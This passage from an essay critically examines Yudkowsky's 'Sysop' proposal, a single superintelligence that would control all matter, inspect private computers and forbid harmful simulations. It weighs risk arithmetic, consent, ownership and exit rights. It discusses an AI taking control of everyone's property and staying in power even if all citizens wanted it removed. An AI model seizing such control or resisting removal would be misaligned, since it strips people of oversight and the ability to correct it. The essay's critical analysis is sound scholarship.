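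The last assumption may often be true, since an engineer can estimate how quickly a crowd will leave a theatre without simulating anybody's thoughts. But if Corwin's result depends on how human-level minds reason about trust and betrayal, his model has to reproduce that reasoning, which may be enough to create citizens. The Sysop would then have to forbid the experiment outright.

Yudkowsky also suggested that historical simulations "use zombies", which in the philosophical sense are beings that behave like people but have no experiences. Bradbury predicted that under such rules everyone would build things that looked, walked and talked as if conscious but fell outside the legal definition. Yudkowsky thought this was the right outcome.

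Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue in *Artificial Persons* that an AI that felt nothing could in principle be a person with the same moral status as a human. They start from John Rawls's view that two "moral powers" are necessary and sufficient for being a full and equal member of society in matters of justice: the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity for a conception of the good, roughly an idea of what makes a life worth living. They argue that neither power requires sentience, but they don't believe that current systems have these powers or that future models will acquire them spontaneously.

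If they are right, the zombies in a faithful simulation of the French Revolution might well be citizens, since they would have to argue about justice and decide what to live for. Many people will find it hard to believe that deleting a being without feelings wrongs it as much as killing a person would. Corwin's subjects raise the opposite problem, since he allowed that they might be a little below human intelligence. If they could suffer but had no sense of justice, they would not count as persons under Rawls's test and would need protection on some other ground. A Sysop that took both concerns seriously would have to protect any mind that can suffer or that passes Rawls's test.

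### Consent by design

Yudkowsky's "Standing Challenge" was to name one concrete thing that people should be able to do but that the Sysop would prevent. Bradbury responded with his case of the conscious girlfriend who takes herself apart after 24 hours. Yudkowsky saw a loophole if a real woman's personality had developed naturally, without coercion or false beliefs, until she wouldn't mind being duplicated, modified, used and exterminated to make somebody a little happy. Bradbury could then borrow a copy of her, modify it to suit him and erase it. Yudkowsky thought there would be nothing morally wrong with this, however horrifying it might seem.

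On this view, whether consent is valid depends on how the person came to give it. Bradbury's creation would remember a decision she never made, so her consent would rest on a false belief. But he could leave out the memory and build someone who, when asked, sincerely doesn't mind. The objection that her consent is worthless because he chose her preferences would also count against Friendly AI, since its programmers choose what it will want at first. Yudkowsky could reply that a Friendly AI would have the time, knowledge and ability to correct its initial values, while a being with one day to live would have very little chance to reconsider. That difference is real but one of degree, so the Sysop would need to know how much reflection is enough.

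The loophole also uses one person's consent to justify what happens to another. Four days later, Yudkowsky insisted that copies are independent citizens. If so, the copy must consent for herself and be free to change her mind in the twenty-third hour. If Bradbury's modifications made that impossible, he would have manufactured her consent after all. Yudkowsky recognized this danger when discussing Lee Corbin, another participant, who seemed willing to copy himself and have the less efficient version commit suicide. Yudkowsky accepted this because Corbin really would not care, but he thought that installing "mental coercions" in a copy might be illegal.

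*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a report on expert forecasts, raises the possibility that some future digital minds may not care whether anyone switches them off, and that companies may have strong incentives to train digital minds not to claim experiences or rights. Either kind of mind might calmly agree to its own deletion, so its agreement would not show whether it was indifferent or had learned to keep quiet.

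Society could avoid some of these judgements by banning certain designs from the start. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends considering such bans, such as one on simulating living people without their consent. That ban would not cover Yudkowsky's imaginary woman, who has consented, but a ban on minds designed to accept their own destruction would cover Bradbury's.

### Looking inside private computers

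Whatever test the Sysop used, it would have to look inside computations that their owners might prefer to keep private, because a program's output does not show whether it contains a citizen. Corwin's experiment might produce only a single number even if it contained citizens, and one of Bradbury's imitations could hold a moving conversation without containing any.

The Sysop could not rule out hidden minds just by limiting the size of private computers. On Yudkowsky's figures, a tenth of a gram of nanocomputer matches a human brain, so the limit would have to be lower than that. But the Sysop would already have promised each person 4.4 × 10¹⁷ kilograms. It would therefore have to inspect even harmless programs, because it could not tell beforehand which were harmless.

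*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) defines digital minds by traits that observers can check objectively and that seem relevant to moral status. An automatic inspector would need a similar kind of criterion. But the definition is meant to identify the main candidates for welfare and rights while leaving aside the dispute over what it takes to have them. Misclassifying a few systems would barely change an estimate of how many digital minds there will be, but a Sysop that made the same mistakes would leave somebody unprotected or stop an innocent program.

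The Sysop would also have to count citizens to collect the right number of allotments. *Futures with Digital Minds* mentions unclear criteria for counting as a difficulty, and copying makes it severe. Suppose a man runs his mind on two machines in exact synchrony, so that he survives if one fails. If the Sysop counts two citizens, he owes an allotment for what he regards as a backup. If it counts one, it must decide how much the two may diverge before the second needs its own allotment.

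The Sysop could inspect a program without reading everything in it. Cryptographers have developed zero-knowledge proofs, which allow someone to prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. An owner might use one to prove that her program contains no citizen while keeping the rest of it private. The Sysop would still have to make sure that her machine ran only that program. The proof would also require a mathematically exact definition of a citizen, which nobody has.

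## The case for a single controller

Inspecting every private computer is a lot to ask, but Yudkowsky thought two dangers justified it. Both arise in a future of many independent superintelligences with no higher authority. Egan's novel *Diaspora* depicts a similar future without superintelligences, made up of polises that are each perhaps a few metres across and home to trillions of minds or more. Yudkowsky complained that the novel never explains why the polises are all at peace. He didn't think that being free, immortal and rich was reason enough.

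His argument for a Sysop has five premises, though he did not number them and said least about the last:

1. Unless something prevents it, people will create one superintelligence after another, and each will run its own polis.
2. Each new one has some chance of attacking its neighbours or of tormenting the minds in its care.
3. If attack beats defence, one aggressor is enough to destroy everyone else.
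4. If defence beats attack, nobody can rescue the inhabitants of a polis that tortures them.
5. One controller underneath all the polises would prevent both, and would be less dangerous than what it prevented.

Yudkowsky thought the contest between attack and defence "could go either way" at the limits of technology, even though weapons had outrun defences during the twentieth century and no existing shield could withstand a direct hit by a nuclear bomb. He therefore wanted a solution that worked whichever side won.

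### Turning over the deck

Yudkowsky compared the series of new AIs to a deck of cards, where anyone who keeps turning them over will eventually reach the ace of spades. His example has fifteen cards. Twelve are good AIs, two are "evil solipsists" (which presumably shut themselves away with their victims), and the last is an aggressor that swallows everyone in the Solar System who isn't already behind a superintelligence's defences.

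In this version, Yudkowsky calls the established polises' defences impregnable, so the polises survive and the victims are people who have no protector yet. Much of the argument depends on twelve good superintelligences being unable to protect these people too, or to stop the newcomer, but he doesn't explain why they couldn't.

Suppose each new AI has a 1% chance of being an aggressor, independently of the others. The chance that a hundred of them include at least one aggressor is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If one aggressor is enough to destroy everybody, a single controller with a 1% chance of being bad looks much safer. But if the other AIs stop an aggressor 99% of the time, each new AI adds only a 0.01% chance of disaster, and a hundred of them add about 1%, which is the same risk as the single controller.

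| Number of AIs | Risk if nobody stops aggressors | Risk if others stop 99% | Risk if others stop 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 9.5% | 1% |
| 10,000 | virtually certain | 63% | 9.5% |

As long as the risks are small, the chance of disaster is roughly the number of AIs, times the chance that each is an aggressor, times the chance that the others fail to stop it. A single controller is safer only if its chance of going bad is below that product. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strongest if superintelligences are easy to make, because their number could then grow without limit while the chance of stopping each aggressor stayed the same.

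An aggressor's chance of success might fall over time, since every good AI that joins makes the next aggressor's task harder. Disaster might therefore never come, whereas an ace is sure to turn up if you deal out a full deck. Suppose each arrival has a 1% chance of being an aggressor, and the first would face no defenders. If the defenders' chance of failing is one in four against the second arrival, one in nine against the third, one in sixteen against the fourth, and so on, the total risk never exceeds about 1.6%, however many AIs arrive. If the chance of failing falls more slowly, to one in two, one in three and one in four, disaster is certain eventually, but it is still less likely than not after a billion billion billion arrivals.

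The 63% chance of meeting at least one aggressor also assumes that each of the hundred AIs turns out good or bad independently. If they all share one design with a 1% chance of being bad, the chance of meeting an aggressor falls to 1%. But if the design is bad, every AI is an aggressor and no good one is left to resist. Many copies of one system are therefore about as risky as a single controller.

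The last quantity is the controller's failure rate, which could be higher or lower than 1%. A single project could receive all the care that a hundred would have to share, which is a reason to expect a lower rate. But a single controller would have no equals to stop it if it failed, and it would have to stay good for as long as it ruled. If it rewrote itself, each revision would also carry a risk. With a 0.01% chance of corruption per revision, the total risk would reach 63% after ten thousand revisions. Yudkowsky expected a Friendly AI to preserve its aims as it grew, so in his view the risk per revision would soon be negligible.

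### The sealed polis

In a sealed polis, Yudkowsky wrote, some ruling class might create and torture "countless trillions of sentient victims".

A simple calculation shows why he took this so seriously. If six billion people each owned a private computer, and one owner in a million used it to torment a trillion minds, those 6,000 owners would have 6,000 trillion victims. That is a million victims for every person whose privacy an inspector would invade.

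The usual reasons for respecting privacy are weaker for computers than for homes. Governments don't put a camera in every home, even though they know that some parents abuse their children. But a teacher, a doctor or a neighbour may notice an abused child, and the number of children in one house is small. Nobody would notice digital minds imprisoned in a sealed computer, and they could outnumber all the people who have ever lived.

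The same arithmetic applies to the inspector, however. Suppose that, without inspection, one thousandth of all computing power would go to torture. A controller that ended this but had a 1% chance of using all computing power for torture itself would make the expected amount ten times larger. That 1% may be much too high, since a controller that went wrong could easily be indifferent to people rather than cruel. Even so, the possibility of hidden abuse justifies universal inspection only if the inspector is so much less likely to commit such abuse than the people it watches that this makes up for its far greater power.

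If defence really does beat attack, a Sysop can't break into a polis that is already defended. It has to take control before then and stop anyone from ever obtaining defences that would keep it out. To be able to rescue every prisoner, it must leave all citizens unable to defend themselves against it.

The dilemma also treats defence as all or nothing. A polis might withstand one attacker of its own size but not an alliance of a hundred. A well-meaning majority could then defeat an aggressor or break into a polis that tortured its inhabitants. Its members would have to discover the abuse and agree to act, and they might misuse their combined strength. If they all enforced one moral code, they might count as a singleton under Bostrom's broad definition, but none of them would control the hardware that the others ran on.

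### A thousand rivals

Yudkowsky's appeal of March 2000 was a cruder argument, which put the odds at 30% with a Sysop and 0.1% for anyone without one. He explained the 0.1% in a message to a subscriber who signed as "sayke", sent during the quarrel with den Otter. If a thousand people want to become "Powers", his word for minds far beyond the human level, they probably can't all do it at the same moment. He concluded that they will fight, and that each has one chance in a thousand of winning.

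Sayke proposed several alternatives to a Sysop. He claimed Alpha Centauri for himself, and Yudkowsky replied that leaving the planet "will protect you from China" but not from Yudkowsky, and that even the Andromeda galaxy would not be far enough from a malevolent Power. Sayke thought mutually assured destruction was cleverer than a Sysop, but Yudkowsky answered that it wouldn't work for nanotechnology, let alone for Minds. Sayke then asked what would happen if he wanted to be the peace pact himself. Yudkowsky said that he couldn't see sayke's source code, and that neither he nor den Otter trusted him. An AI built to keep the peace would at least not have to be one of the contestants.

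The figure of 0.1% is correct only if exactly one contestant survives and all of them start with equal chances. If 500 of the thousand survived, each would have started with an even chance of survival. A Sysop with a 30% chance of working offers better odds only if fewer than 300 contestants are expected to survive. Suppose instead that the contest ends either with one winner or with a lasting stalemate that everyone survives. A contestant should then prefer the Sysop only if he is at least 70% sure that there will be one winner. Yudkowsky thought so, but his brief dismissals of escape and deterrence don't establish it.

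The two options also fail in different ways. If the Sysop fails, everyone may die, which would happen 70% of the time by Yudkowsky's figure. If the rivals fight, somebody may well win, and the winner might spare the losers and the billions who never took part. Someone who mainly wants to survive personally could therefore choose the Sysop, while someone who mainly wants humanity to have descendants could choose the contest.

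Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) later debated at length the assumption that the winner takes everything. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* collects their arguments over how fast AI would advance and how widely the gains would spread. Yudkowsky thought one self-improving AI could pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expected progress to come from many competitors who learned from one another. If Hanson is right, the thousand rivals would be more like firms in a market than duellists.

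In a message of August 2001, Brian Atkins, who worked with Yudkowsky at the Singularity Institute, argued that all matter must eventually come under somebody's control, and that a single "Blight", a malevolent superintelligence, could wipe everyone out. "What is the stable state if not Sysop or total death?" he asked, and he challenged critics to propose something better.

Sandberg proposed a constantly evolving society that suffers disasters and develops countermeasures. He called stable states "dead states". Brian Atkins replied that he wanted an underlying layer, like the American constitution, that would prevent a slide towards death without freezing society or limiting what people built on top of it. He also rejected the idea that the world could simply absorb smaller disasters, since he wouldn't like even one that killed 100,000 people. Humanity's survival of the nuclear age so far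 did not reassure him about a world where six billion individuals had far greater powers.

But stability is a matter of degree. A society with a 0.1% chance of destroying itself each year would have a 90% chance of lasting a century and a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. It would not be stable in Atkins's sense, but it would give people many years to find a better arrangement than anyone could design in 2001. Atkins is right that any constant risk is fatal in the long run, so his opponents need a society whose risks keep falling. He needs one too, because the Sysop could also fail.

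### Competition without an aggressor

Independent powers could ruin the future even if none of them were evil. Bostrom points out that an arms race is costly even if it never leads to war. Each side would be better off if both stopped, but neither can safely stop alone. A single controller could end the race by removing the need for it. If it formed early enough, it could also prevent one state or person from using a technological lead to seize most of the world's resources.

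Bostrom's largest example is a race to settle space, taken from Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). Hanson imagines "seeds" that land at stars, grow into colonies and launch more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights over unclaimed stars, so each star belongs to whoever gets there first. Colonists have different aims, but only the fastest remain at the frontier.

A colony that has grown for some time can launch N seeds, and one seed in A survives the journey, so N/A new colonies result. If N/A is 2, the colonists could leave a little earlier or fly a little faster and pull ahead, and they would still keep up their numbers with fewer survivors. The pressure to leave earlier or fly faster stops only when N/A has fallen to 1. At the frontier, a colony that launches a million seeds loses 999,999 of them on average, and all its growth goes into replacing those losses.

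In Hanson's model, making seeds twice as penetrating reduces the number required to its square root. A million such seeds do as well as a trillion ordinary ones, and if penetration doubles again, a thousand are enough. Frontier colonists would therefore devote heavy resources to making seeds tougher as well as faster, and anyone who used those resources for a pleasant life would fall behind.

In Hanson's model, the colonists could pass through whole regions and leave vast resources unused, because few of them would remain far behind the frontier and those who did would be hurrying to catch up. Hanson offers this as a possible explanation of why the sky looks empty. If other people would have used the resources in these regions to live well, the loss comes partly from what the colonists burn and partly from what goes unused because nobody stays.

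Wei Dai raised a doubt on the Extropians list soon after Hanson announced the paper there in March 1998. He suggested that the interior might escape relatively unharmed if each region concentrated its resources on its border. Hanson doubted that this would last very long but said that somebody would have to work out a model. *Space races* points out that the outcome may also depend on how far settlers travel. Hanson's settlers make short hops, so selection acts over many generations. Long-range settlement would involve few generations and limited resources, so competition might lead to different strategies.

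A controller would also have to exist before the first seeds left. Hanson thought it especially hard to enforce property rights against seeds travelling at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. The Sysop would deal with this by building its rules into the seeds. It still could not bind another civilisation expanding from elsewhere, and a peaceful singleton that met one might have to join the race.

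The same pressure could change what people are like at home. Suppose one upload spends part of her computing power on music, and her copies increase by 90% a month. Another gives up music, and her copies double every month. If the two groups start at the same size, the second is about 169 times as large after a hundred months. Bostrom develops this worry in a companion paper, *The Future of Human Evolution*, and suggests that a singleton could change which traits help people to multiply. *Meditations on Moloch*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes the general pattern, in which anyone who refuses to sacrifice something valuable for a competitive advantage loses to those who do.

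Yudkowsky's fixed division of resources would already help the music lover, because the other woman's copies could not take her share. The copies would outnumber her, but she could go on listening. Protecting her requires somebody strong enough to enforce property rights, but they would not need to control what citizens do with their computers. The Hear This Idea podcast episode *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future* covers world government, strong global coordination and a lasting advantage for defence as ways to escape undesirable competition. If defence were strong enough, owners could protect their own shares.

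Hanson accepted much of the premise. Hanson (2003) told Bradbury that advanced life cannot take over its own evolution in the long run, short of "a unified control over the universe". In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) wrote that the character of future settlers depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Neither claim implies that unified control would be good, since a controller that escaped selection would also escape the competition that punishes mistakes.

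Bostrom describes how competition between states can limit the damage from bad government. When one state adopts a ruinous economic system, others may overtake it, its people may emigrate, and better ideas may reach it from abroad. Its neighbours can also inspire reform or revolution by showing that people can live differently. The subjects of a bad singleton would have none of these remedies, although a good singleton might deliberately preserve different societies within itself.

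An essay at Econlib (2005) argues that rival states have also made totalitarian rule hard to sustain. A regime can last only if each generation of leaders passes power to committed successors. While freer countries exist, the regime must either expose those successors to demoralising foreign influences or fall dangerously behind. The essay concludes that the great political danger is movement towards world government and the great technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession. A bad Sysop would present both dangers, because it would have no rivals and would never need a successor.

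The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people could not "vote with their feet" against a government that covered the whole world. *Singleton*, a post on the risks and benefits of one world government, gives more weight to the benefits. It suggests that such a government would reduce the danger of nuclear war and fight pandemics with a comprehensive global strategy, but it counts a stable tyranny with mass surveillance as an existential risk in itself. A supporter of the Sysop can accept these warnings about human governments, but they are also objections to the Sysop if it might behave like a bad government.

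### The vulnerable world

In 2019 Bostrom published a version of the argument that doesn't depend on superintelligence. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A white ball is a technology that greatly benefits people, and a black ball is one that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He stresses in his final remarks, reproduced in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, that humanity can take balls out but can't put them back.

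According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". Hanson, who quotes the paper in his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, lists the features of that condition: limited capacity for preventive policing, limited capacity for global governance, and people with diverse motives. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction. He also considers technologies that give powerful states a strong incentive to use their weapons, for instance by striking first.

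If nuclear weapons were easy to make, a very small share of the population could cause mass destruction. If one person in ten million wanted to use such a weapon, a world of eight billion would contain 800 of them, and a police force that stopped 99% would still miss eight. Bostrom concludes that stabilising such a world would require much stronger policing and global governance. He discusses other remedies, such as giving up dangerous technologies, developing protective ones first, and changing people's preferences, but thinks they have serious limits.

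Bostrom's argument doesn't show that a Sysop is needed. If the weapon needed a rare material, governments could control that material and leave computers alone. Control of computing becomes necessary only if the black ball is something people can make with a computer, such as a hostile superintelligence or a design for destructive nanobots. Yudkowsky was worried about these cases, but Bostrom's hypothesis could be true even if they were impossible.

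Bostrom says that the hypothesis gives a reason for stronger policing and governance, roughly in proportion to its probability, but that other considerations may outweigh it. Proving the hypothesis was not his main aim. Maxwell Tabarrok (2022), in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, argues that fast and broad technological progress can lower the chance of drawing a black ball. For example, a society with excellent vaccines might survive an engineered virus that would have destroyed it earlier. He also thinks that a global surveillance state might fail to reduce existential risk and might even increase it. In the discussion of his essay, Tabarrok conceded that he had sometimes written as though Bostrom's argument were a complete case for surveillance, but he still rejected the narrower claim. Hanson (2018) likewise doubted that the world was becoming more vulnerable in this way,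 and warned against relying too heavily on governance for extreme scenarios.

Yudkowsky's old estimate illustrates how much the controller's reliability matters. Suppose that an uncontrolled world survives if and only if the hypothesis is false, and that a failed controller is as bad as a black ball. A controller that works 30% of the time is then worth building only if the hypothesis is more than 70% likely, while one that works 99% of the time is worth building if the hypothesis is more than 1% likely. People who agree on how likely the hypothesis is can therefore still disagree about whether to build the controller, because they disagree about how reliable it would be.

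*The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a blog post that traces Yudkowsky's later change of mind, describes a conference in about 2001 where he proposed the Sysop to an audience of five. The treaty he now wants would address the same fear, that one bad superintelligence is enough to cause catastrophe, by trying to stop anyone from building a superintelligence. Like the Sysop, the treaty would restrict access to computing, but governments would enforce it. They would have to stop every secret project for as long as nobody knew how to build a safe AI.

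## Ownership, consent and the right to leave

Worley's objection would apply even if the Sysop never made a mistake. He argued that whatever his nanobots make from his matter is his, and that most problems in history come from people trying to control resources that don't belong to them. He also thought such control damages people's minds. In his view, people who have never been free can't think of the best uses for freedom, so they keep the old system going. He thought superintelligences could cure themselves of this with "just a little re coding", and that designers could build AIs that never learned to act under someone else's control.

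Worley then made the political claim that "anarchy results in optimization", and hoped that nearly everyone on the list already accepted it. Critics say that people are too stupid and slow for anarchy to work efficiently. Worley thought this was only half true of humans and did not apply to brilliant, fast minds. He therefore preferred freedom to a safe cage, though he admitted that either would be better than the present, which he called "a cage with sharp spikes sticking inwards".

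The claim about ownership is moral and the claim about anarchy is empirical, so either could be true without the other. Even if anarchy worked badly, Worley could still say that he owned his computronium.

### What an owner may do

Yudkowsky had already promised people that they would own their computronium, so the dispute was over what ownership includes. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick observes in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that we may do anything we like to a tool, subject only to the moral limits on using it on other people. A tool lent to us on condition that we avoid certain uses is not completely ours.

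By this test, Worley could still fully own a computer that refuses to burn down his neighbour's house, because property rights don't include a right to commit arson. But owners can normally keep other people out, and Worley could never keep the Sysop out. If the Sysop wrongly refused a harmless request, he couldn't use his own matter to do anything about it.

In March 2000, sayke suspected that any controller would come to think of what it controlled as "my stuff". Yudkowsky replied that humans have "whole symphonies of emotional tones" attached to ownership and that a young AI would have none. He may have been right, but even a trustee without greed has power over your house if you need his approval for everything you do in it.

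Worley's principle also has an exception for created people, the case where the Sysop would most want to intervene. If I own everything my machines make from my matter, then I own any person my computer creates. Yudkowsky denied creators any such right, and thought that a mind that became conscious inside a simulation could leave it and never speak to its creator again. Libertarians who believe that people own themselves have to agree that creators don't own the people they create, just as they agree that parents don't own their children.

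### Who owned the Solar System

Worley would also need a right to the raw material. Nobody owned Jupiter in 2001, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim it. John Locke held that people come to own unowned things by mixing their labour with them. Nozick asks whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea owns the sea or has just wasted the juice. Self-copying nanobots make this a practical problem, because a small batch could spread through every asteroid with no further labour from its owner. Nozick keeps a version of Locke's condition that taking something must not leave others worse off, and a person who took the whole Solar System would break it.

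If nobody owned the planets, the Sysop would not be stealing them from Worley, but its claim to them would be no better than his. If humanity owned them in common, the co-owners could reasonably divide them equally and attach conditions, such as a ban on using a share to build a torture chamber. Nearly all the computronium Worley ever had would then be like the borrowed tool.

That reasoning doesn't cover what people already owned. The Sysop would also take control of Worley's house and old computer before anyone had a choice. A fair share of Jupiter might be generous compensation, but it doesn't by itself justify taking them without asking.

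### Does anarchy optimise?

Worley offered no evidence for his empirical claim, and military defence is a more serious objection to anarchy than stupidity. In *Re: Liberty vs. Extropy*, Raymond Van De Walker (1999) had told the list that he knew of no solution to the free-rider problem of military protection. A society without taxes can't raise enough force to resist neighbours that tax. His examples of radically libertarian arrangements that lost to taxing states were medieval Iceland and the Law Merchant, the private commercial law of late-feudal Europe. Even David Friedman, an economist who defends anarchism in *The Machinery of Freedom*, calls national defence the hard problem.

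Intelligence doesn't solve the free-rider problem. If a shared defence yields ten units of benefit for every unit spent, spread evenly over a thousand polises, a polis that contributes one unit gets back a hundredth of a unit, so contributing leaves it worse off however intelligent it is. Superintelligences might, however, make agreements that humans can't, for instance by showing one another their source code to prove that each will contribute if the others do. Worley's claim depends on some such agreement being possible, but he didn't argue that it is.

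Brian Atkins thought that greater intelligence would make anarchy more dangerous, because anyone less intelligent than the smartest mind would be exposed to inventions they couldn't defend against. Even if everybody permanently reached the same level, he thought, groups could gang up on individuals. Robert Bradbury, who was less worried, pointed out that the immune system already fights off hostile organisms without constant attention, and that nanotechnology or AI on an overwhelming scale would give off heat that others could recognise. Atkins asked whether he would have to keep up with a superintelligence just to keep his defences working, and what would happen to people whose defences failed.

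Bradbury's point about heat applies better to detecting armies than to detecting prisons. By the figures in Yudkowsky's glossary, a trillion minds running at human speed would need about 100,000 tonnes of nanocomputer and ten trillion watts, roughly half the power that humanity uses today. Neighbours could easily detect that much heat, but if everyone had a right to far larger computers, they could not tell from the heat whether a particular one contained a library or a trillion prisoners.

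What anarchy is supposed to optimise also matters. In the same message, Bradbury suggested that human beings might turn out to be an inefficient use of local resources under evolution on extropian principles. He asked whether an extropian could defend the matter and energy needed to remain intact. Worley would presumably say that his atoms are his own, however badly he uses them. If so, ownership limits optimisation, and he can't rely on the success of one to support the other.

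Worley may prefer danger to confinement for himself, but if one aggressor can destroy everyone, his neighbours have to accept the danger too.

### A society nobody may destroy

In August 2001 a subscriber who signed as "Reason" asked what would stop a group from using its freedom to dismantle the Sysop and set up a system in which nobody was free. Reason concluded that only force by the Sysop could stop the group. A society that people are not free to destroy is not truly libertarian, so no truly libertarian society can exist.

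Brian Atkins agreed that the Sysop would stop them, but said that the only coercion came from their own attempt to coerce others. He said everyone would be absolutely free, except that they couldn't "mess with anyone who doesn't want to be messed with". This is a good answer to the case Reason described. Most libertarians allow force against aggressors, and few would want a definition of liberty that protects a coup by slave-owners.

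But Atkins's answer doesn't cover peaceful opponents. Citizens who wanted to replace the Sysop with a treaty among themselves would not be coercing anybody. Atkins said people could still get rid of the Sysop, but only by convincing it that this was the most Friendly action. It would therefore stay if it disagreed, even if everyone wanted it gone.

### The minimal state and its beginnings

Nozick wrote *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* partly to show anarchists that a state could be legitimate if it only protected rights. His "minimal state" protects all its citizens against violence, theft and fraud, and enforces contracts. The Sysop would do similar work, probably without taxes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick still held in 2001 that a society may coercively demand only an "ethics of respect", a set of rights against interference.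 Yudkowsky's rules come close to that, but they go further by requiring creators to give each new mind enough matter to live on.

For Nozick, an organization counts as a state only if it announces that it will, as far as it can, punish everyone it discovers using force without its permission. The Sysop would instead make such force impossible, so it would have nobody to punish. To do that, it would have to be present in everyone's property beforehand, whereas Nozick's police can stay outside until they have a reason to enter.

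The two also treat rights differently. Nozick regards rights as "side constraints", limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal, even the goal of protecting rights. He contrasts this with a "utilitarianism of rights", which would violate some rights to minimise total violations. A utilitarian of this kind might punish an innocent man to stop a mob from killing and burning. An AI that takes control of everyone's matter to prevent war and torture reasons the same way, since most of the owners have done nothing wrong. But Nozick avoids saying whether side constraints still hold when breaking them would avert "catastrophic moral horror". The torture of a trillion minds would count as that if anything would, so a follower of Nozick could accept the Sysop if the danger were certain enough and nothing milder would work.

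Nozick's state is also supposed to arise without conquest. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) describes the first steps. People join competing protection agencies, economies of scale and voluntary mergers reduce the number of agencies, and eventually one dominates. A superintelligence could in principle become a Sysop this way, by offering protection to anyone who let it control their matter. Others might trust its customers more once those customers could no longer attack anyone. Yudkowsky's version leaves out this stage because the Sysop has to take control before a rival does. It also requires a single controller, while Nozick's process might end in several minimal states in different territories.

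Even Nozick's protective agency must deal with people who refuse to join and insist on judging for themselves whether someone has wronged them. Nozick lets the agency forbid them to enforce their rights in ways that endanger its clients, if it compensates them for the disadvantage. The cheapest compensation is usually free protection. Worley would receive that and his share of the Solar System, which would more than cover his losses if those losses were material.

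Some people don't want compensation. In *SciAm*, a message about nanotechnology and cryonics, Bradbury (2001) said he wouldn't want to live in a world managed by any intelligent Sysop, however friendly. He attributed this to growing up next to New Hampshire, the "Live free or die" state. Murray Rothbard, an economist and individualist anarchist, had already argued that a single fervent anarchist whom no payment could console is enough to defeat Nozick's theory. He made the argument in *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, a chapter from one of his books that appears in Mises Daily.

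Under Rothbard's test, whoever is hardest to please has a veto, and nobody could fully compensate the prisoners of a sealed polis either. But he is right that an agency has not obtained your consent if it takes your property, sets the price and decides that the price is fair, even if the price is very high.

### Necessity without authority

Other anarchists deny that any agency could have the authority that governments claim. Michael Huemer, in *The Problem of Political Authority* (2013), judges governments by the standards we would apply to a private person who did the same things. In his example, a lifeboat is filling with water and the passengers won't bail. One of them may force the others to bail at gunpoint, but he may not then make them pray or hand over their money, because the emergency gives him no general right to obedience.

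Yudkowsky had written in a similar spirit in February 1999, when he refused to grant people "special moral rights" just because they called themselves a government. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he also argued against regulating AI, saying that "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" doesn't work well as a social process because it fails as soon as someone else says the same thing. His objection to legislators applies equally to programmers who launch an AI that they expect to take charge of all matter.

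However, Yudkowsky's case for the Sysop did not rest on anyone's status. When a subscriber called Emlyn complained that nobody knew what the Sysop would forbid, Yudkowsky answered that the real question was how far people expected it to decide correctly. Huemer could accept part of this, since the man with the gun in his boat example must at least be right about the leak. But that man must also put the gun away once the boat is dry, whereas the Sysop's emergency would never end, because anyone with enough computronium could build a prison at any time.

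A permanent danger might justify a permanent guard, though Huemer's argument would still limit what the guard may do. The guard could stop an attack or free a prisoner, but it would need some further reason to control a starship whose crew threatened nobody.

### A framework with no way out

Nozick ends his book by presenting the minimal state as a framework in which people can try out many utopias. The Fraser Institute quotes his view that there is no reason to think one community will be ideal for everyone. Under this framework, people may found any community they like and recruit anyone who wants to join, even if its internal rules are far from libertarian. The "Sysop skins" described earlier are close to this idea. The Sysop would also be better than any human government at preventing communities from locking their members in.

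In Nozick's framework, members can leave. A monk who has signed away his property can still walk out of the monastery, which is much of the reason for calling its strict rules voluntary. Under the Sysop, a person could leave any skin in the same way, but not the system underneath, which they may never have chosen. David Hume raised the same objection to theories of government by consent in his 1748 essay *Of the Original Contract*. He argued that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep doesn't consent to the captain's rule by staying there when he could only leave by jumping into the sea.

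Yudkowsky's standard of consent was stricter than that of Hume's opponents. He imagined people living as the heroine of the television series *Buffy the Vampire Slayer*, with her outlook and memories. They would have to keep enough memory of the outside world to give continuous informed consent, because the real Buffy wouldn't agree to being stuck in her world. Forgetting everything would be permissible only if the simulated person would also consent and would be willing to take the old memories back afterwards.

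Someone who accepted a share of the Solar System on the first day might have consented to the Sysop then, but by this standard consent can lapse. A citizen who changed her mind a century later could leave Buffy's world but would have no way to leave the Sysop's.

### The starship and the lifeboat

In Yudkowsky's scenario, Corwin couldn't escape the Sysop by starship, because it would already control the matter he built the ship from. He could still travel to Alpha Centauri, provided that nobody had colonised it or declared it a tourist reserve. But the same rules would apply there, and emigrants have usually wanted to escape a law as well as a place.

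This explains how the Sysop could follow Corwin, but not why it would have the right to. If the ship came out of his own share, he would not be taking anyone else's property, so Yudkowsky has to justify the control by the danger to other people. The most obvious potential victims are minds that Corwin has not yet created.

Jim Fehlinger put the question more systematically. Yudkowsky had challenged critics to name a concrete thing the Sysop might forbid, and Fehlinger offered three. Borrowing from Egan's novel *Permutation City*, he asked whether one person could split off a universe of his own and leave the Sysop and everyone else irrevocably behind. He also asked whether two friends could go together, and whether all the citizens could unanimously agree to leave the Sysop.

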